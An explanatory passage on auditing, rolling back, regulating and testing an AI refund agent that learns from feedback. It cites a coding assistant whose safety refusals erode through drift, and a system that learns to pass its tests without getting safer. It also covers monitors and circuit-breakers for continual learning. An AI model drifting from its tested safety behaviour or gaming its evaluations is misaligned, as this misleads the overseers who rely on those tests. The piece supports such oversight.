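The reason and the evidence need separate fields because the reason may be wrong. If the reviewer opened the wrong order, her reason will sound just as convincing, but the order number in the evidence won't match the claim. A program can quickly check for this mismatch, and that check would have caught the mistake about opened headphones before it became a rule.

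The system version has four parts because a change in any of them can alter the decision. For example, an entry may work better with one model than with its replacement.

Ordinary software logs leave much of this out. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* notes that these logs usually include inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, but argues that many serious failures come from confusion about roles, poor delegation, or oversight that nobody exercised. A log of the refund agent's tool calls would show that someone reversed the payment, but not whether she was entitled to make that reversal a rule.

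### Tracing a bad refund in July

In July the agent pays $240 to a customer who says her parcel never arrived. She has no receipt, and the courier's records later show she signed for it. The shop wants to know why the agent paid.

The investigator starts with the session log, which lists every memory entry that reached the prompt and its version number. Entry 212 had reached the prompt, but as version 2. Version 1 made an exception when "the courier has confirmed a loss." On 10 May, an automatic job that shortens old entries had changed this to "the parcel is lost." Under the new wording, the customer's own statement was enough for the exception to apply.

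Finding an entry in the prompt doesn't prove that it caused the payment, so the investigator reruns the claim on a copy of the agent with payments disabled. She tests each version of the entry ten times because a model's answers vary from run to run. The agent approves payment in nine runs with version 2 and none with version 1, so the shortened wording is very probably the cause.

She can now also find the other claims affected by the error by searching for sessions that retrieved version 2. The search finds 46 claims, 31 of which the agent paid without confirmation from the courier. The shop checks all 31, restores version 1 and stops the job from rewriting approved rules. Neither the reviewer nor the manager did anything wrong. The maintainer should have seen the new version before the agent used it.

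This investigation would be much harder if the feedback had been trained into the model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that harm from a system that learns in use might come from its original training, what it learned later, or the interaction of the two. The refund investigator could separate these causes because she could swap one sentence and keep everything else the same. To test one training example the same way, she would have to retrain the model without it.

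### What deletion leaves behind

| Change to undo | How to undo it | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Memory entry | Delete it, with its summaries, derived entries and copies | Old session records from which the agent could learn it again |
| Threshold | Set the old number | Verdicts collected while the other number was in force |
| Weight update | Reload the earlier checkpoint | Memory entries that the later model wrote |
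| One training example | Return to the checkpoint before it and repeat all later training without it | Anything outside the weights that came from the example |

Deleting one memory entry has different effects from rolling back the whole memory. If the shop restores the copy from 1 March, it loses entry 212 and every good entry added since then. It also brings back entry 87, the rule never to ask regular customers for receipts. If the shop deletes only entry 212, the agent has no rule on receipts. In both cases, someone has to decide which rule should apply now.

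To delete an entry completely, the shop also needs to know where its content went. Each summary or derived entry should list the entries it came from, so that a program can follow the links and find everything derived from the deleted entry. If some of those entries also rest on other, sound evidence, the system should rebuild them from it. The shop should also record that it withdrew the rule and why. Otherwise the agent may read its old sessions, see that it used to pay such claims, and write the rule again.

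A threshold is easy to restore, but if the shop has changed models since, it should check the old number against recent audits first.

Removing one example from the weights is the hardest case. Reversing the step that the example caused is not enough, because every later step depended on it. For example, a model might have a single weight $\theta$ that starts at 0 and is trained with a step size of 0.5. A bad example with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-10)^2$ moves the weight to 5, and a good example with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$ then moves it to 3.5. If the operator subtracts the 5 that the bad example added, the weight ends at −1.5. The good example alone would have moved it from 0 to 1. The subtraction leaves the weight further from the right answer, 2, than it was before.

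A real model has billions of weights and is trained over many thousands of steps. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a harmful pattern from weights to brain surgery, and says nobody knows how to do it reliably. Repeating the training without the example works if the operator kept the earlier checkpoint and all the later data, but each further update adds to the training that must be repeated. An operator who expects to remove examples can train separate adapters on separate batches of feedback, then retrain only the adapter that used the example. This won't remove the example's influence from any memories the agent wrote while using that adapter.

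### Personal data and defensive reasons

A full record also contains personal data about customers and reviewers. The shop can limit this by storing references instead of copies. The record above gives a claim number and mentions a card slip, but the slip itself stays in the order system. If the shop later has to erase the customer's data, it erases the slip, and the record still shows who approved the rule and why. The investigator can then no longer check the slip, but this matters less if the rule also cites written policy.

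The record identifies reviewer 12, so a manager could count how often others reverse her decisions. If she expects that, she will probably write reasons that protect her. "Not in line with policy" is hard to criticise and fits almost any refusal, but nobody can derive a rule about receipts from it. She may also stop overriding the agent in doubtful cases, because she will rarely be blamed for a payment she left alone.

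This matters more when the shop uses the reasons to change the agent. The law firm DLA Piper recommends that companies record and analyse overrides, and feed patterns of disagreement back into monitoring, training and updates to models or rules. If forty defensive reasons all cite "policy", the analysis will find a strong pattern that doesn't reflect the real reasons for the overrides.

Asking the reviewer for facts should help. A form can ask which document was missing, which paragraph applies and whether she would decide the next such case the same way. It should also let her answer "I don't know" or "I made a mistake", with no penalty for mistakes she reports herself. It shouldn't offer a reason drafted by the agent, because a tired reviewer will accept it as readily as she approves a routine request.

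The shop must be able to investigate a reviewer who approves refunds for her friends, so it can't promise never to use the records against a reviewer. But it can have one person outside the refunds team keep the key that links numbers to names, and state in advance when that person may use it.

### Which rules bind whom

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on these questions, but its strictest duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. An ordinary refund agent most likely falls outside them. If the shop also let the agent decide which customers may buy on credit, the high-risk rules could well apply.

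These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product law. Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A switch from fixed weights to weekly training might count as a significant design change, but one new memory entry probably wouldn't.

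The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission publishes the text online, with a page for each article. Five articles bear on feedback:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to spot risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, does the article list minimum contents, which include the identity of the people who verified a result.
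- Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stop it, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.
- Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such feedback loops as a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data that it later receives. The headphones entry, which produced refusals that then seemed to confirm it, is a loop of this kind.
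- Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Employers must also tell workers before they use such a system at the workplace.
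- Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification.

These articles protect a person's power to override a decision, but let the organisation choose who may turn the override into a rule. The six-month period is also too short for some investigations. If the shop deleted the session log of 26 February at the end of August, someone investigating the July refund in October could no longer see the case that led to the rule. An operator would do better to keep the evidence while the change is in use and for some time after, as far as data protection law allows.

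artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 matters most for systems that keep learning, because it exempts from this definition changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

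Providers that set limits before release are therefore more likely to qualify for the exemption. The documentation for a lending agent might state that its memory can gain rules about which documents to request but not about who qualifies for a loan, that the provider will test each rule by replaying 200 past cases, and that the threshold will stay between 3% and 10%. A statement such as "The agent will improve from feedback" would probably not qualify, because an assessor couldn't tell from it how the system will change.

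Under the Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. Since the Omnibus, the original provider must then supply the technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. These obligations don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company that teaches a bought agent new rules should therefore find out early whether it is still legally only a deployer.

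The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer can choose to include one in its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each, as long as it stays within the plan.

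US bank regulators dealt with overrides more directly. Their 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7, treated an override as a sign that a model might not be working as intended. It advised banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides, track how the overridden cases turned out, and consider revising the model if overrides were frequent or consistently improved the results. The same advice applies well to a refund agent. If reviewers reverse 30% of its decisions on electronics and later audits show that the reviewers were right, the agent needs to be changed so that reviewers don't have to keep correcting it.

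The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and is meant mostly for banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announces the same guidance for the national banks and savings associations that the OCC supervises. *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes that the new text sets no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements. The OCC says that generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance's scope because they are new and changing fast. Banks that run AI agents can still follow SR 11-7's advice on overrides, though the current guidance doesn't direct them to do so.

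### Testing an agent that keeps changing

All of these rules depend on some idea of which system the testers approved. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, put the difficulty formally. Let $x$ be a request and $z$ the system's internal state, which includes its memories and settings as well as its weights. The system draws its answer from the distribution

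$$p(\cdot \mid z, x).$$

Tests before release measure the agent's answers in its original state $z_0$. After a month of feedback the state is $z_{30}$, and the same request can get a different answer. If each customer has her own memory, there are as many states as customers, and the tests covered none of them.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative counts only changes to weights as continual learning, and treats memory as a lookup that the operator can correct by deleting a document. That distinction is fair when the concern is removing what an agent has learned. For testing, the wider definition used by Pacchiardi and colleagues fits the evidence better, because memory alone can change an agent a great deal. The coding agent that refused far fewer requests for malicious code after three rounds of ordinary bug fixing had the same weights throughout.

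A system can also drift even when each lesson it learns looks reasonable. The Oxford piece describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users object when it refuses a request. Many are security professionals with good reasons, so the assistant learns that people who object are usually legitimate. After thousands of such conversations, it refuses much less often than it did in its safety tests. A refund agent could drift in the same way if it learned from customers who complained about a refusal and turned out to be right. It could end up paying anyone who complains, a policy no reviewer would have approved.

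One of the Oxford proposals is a drift bound, a limit on how far a system may move from its tested state before someone must test it again. The shop could keep 200 fixed claims and count how many the agent now decides differently. That count would include intended changes. The receipt rule changes 13 of the 200 decisions, or 6.5%, all as intended, so a 5% limit that blocked updates would block this one. The same limit would be useful as a trigger for a new test, after which the shop would start counting again from the new version.

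The piece also proposes logs of what a system has learned, a separation between parts that may learn and parts that hold safety behaviour, certification that continues during use, and evaluation reports that state how long they remain valid. It says that none of this is fully developed. It also describes a problem with frequent testing, which is that a system that learns from every interaction will also learn from its tests and might get better at passing them without getting safer. An operator can avoid this by testing a copy that can't store anything and discarding it afterwards.

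Pacchiardi and colleagues want testers to study how a system changes as well as how it behaves at one moment. They propose running many copies of the agent through long series of sessions in a sandbox. Some copies handle requests the testers wrote, others deal with simulated users who react to the agent's answers, and others choose their own next steps. At regular intervals the testers switch learning off, measure each copy's abilities and tendencies, and switch learning back on. The refund shop could run twenty copies through a simulated year and see how many end up refusing to refund opened headphones.

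The results would then be used to train a monitor that predicts how the agent is likely to change, given its current state and next inputs. If the predictions became uncertain or indicated a problem, a "circuit-breaker" would pause learning or roll it back. The operator could also cap how much the agent learns before the next test, so that the predictions stay reliable.

This proposal has no results yet, and Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways it could fail. Small differences in early experience might grow until prediction becomes impossible, as with long-range weather forecasts. Or the agent might have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the sandbox might reveal only some of them. Stored content that influences later searches can reinforce itself, so an agent with one wrong entry may settle into a pattern that the other nineteen copies never show. The test can therefore reveal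 such a pattern but can't rule it out, even if all twenty copies behave well.

The simplest alternative is to test the whole agent after every change. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this would be ideal, but consider it infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. In an invented example, a full test of 1,000 conversations at 20 cents each costs $200. A shop that makes 15 shared changes a month would pay $3,000 a month, which many shops could afford. If it also kept a memory for each of 50,000 customers, and each memory changed once a month, testing those changes would add $10 million a month.

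The cost is a good reason to test less often, but not to rely only on replaying related cases before each release. If each change has a 1% chance of doing harm that the replay misses, there is a 26% chance that at least one of 30 changes does such harm.

A rough formula can help to set the interval. Let $C$ be the cost of a full test, including the time people spend reading the results, $\lambda$ the number of harmful changes that slip through per day, and $h$ the daily loss from each until someone finds it. If the shop tests every $T$ days and each test finds every harmful change, such a change is in use for $T/2$ days on average. The total cost per day is

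$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{\lambda h T}{2}, \quad\text{which is lowest when}\quad T=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda h}}.$$

If the shop makes one change a day, 1% of changes are harmful, each harmful change loses $40 a day and a test costs $2,000, the shop should test every 100 days. If each harmful change loses $1,000 a day, it should test every 20 days. These intervals are somewhat too long because real tests miss some faults. The shop should also run a full test as soon as it switches to a new model, whatever the schedule. Customers' own memories are too numerous to test individually, but the shop can include a random sample of them in each round.

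The shop won't know $\lambda$ and $h$ when it starts. It can estimate them later from its change records, using the number of harmful changes each test found, how long each change had been in use, and how much it had cost by then.
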